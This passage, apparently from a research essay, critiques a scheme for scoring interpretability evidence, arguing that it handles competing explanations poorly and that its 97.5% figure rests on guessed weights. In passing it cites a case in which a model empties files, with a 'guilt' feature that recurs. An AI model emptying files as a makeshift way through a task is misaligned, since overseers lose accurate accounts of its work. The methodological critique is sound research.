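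More runs can reduce the first problem, and writing down the claim helps expose the last. But the scheme handles competing explanations poorly because it scores one claim at a time. Suppose the "guilt" feature recurs in the next snapshot whenever the model empties files. The scheme would give the guilt claim a point, but the feature would recur just as reliably if it responded to makeshift solutions, so the recurrence doesn't show which explanation is right. A reviewer would need to score both claims and give points only for evidence that favours one over the other, though the true explanation might still be one that nobody had thought of.

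People may also trust the final number more than they should. The 97.5% comes from a guessed starting value and three guessed weights, and other defensible choices lower it to 45%. For the emptied files, such choices give results from 1% to 68%. Lan and colleagues similarly worry that passing a checklist can give a study a "false sense of rigor", and they treat any calculated score as a suggestion that people can use or ignore. Until somebody measures the weights, a developer using such a scheme would do better to publish the class, the severity and the list of evidence without the percentage.
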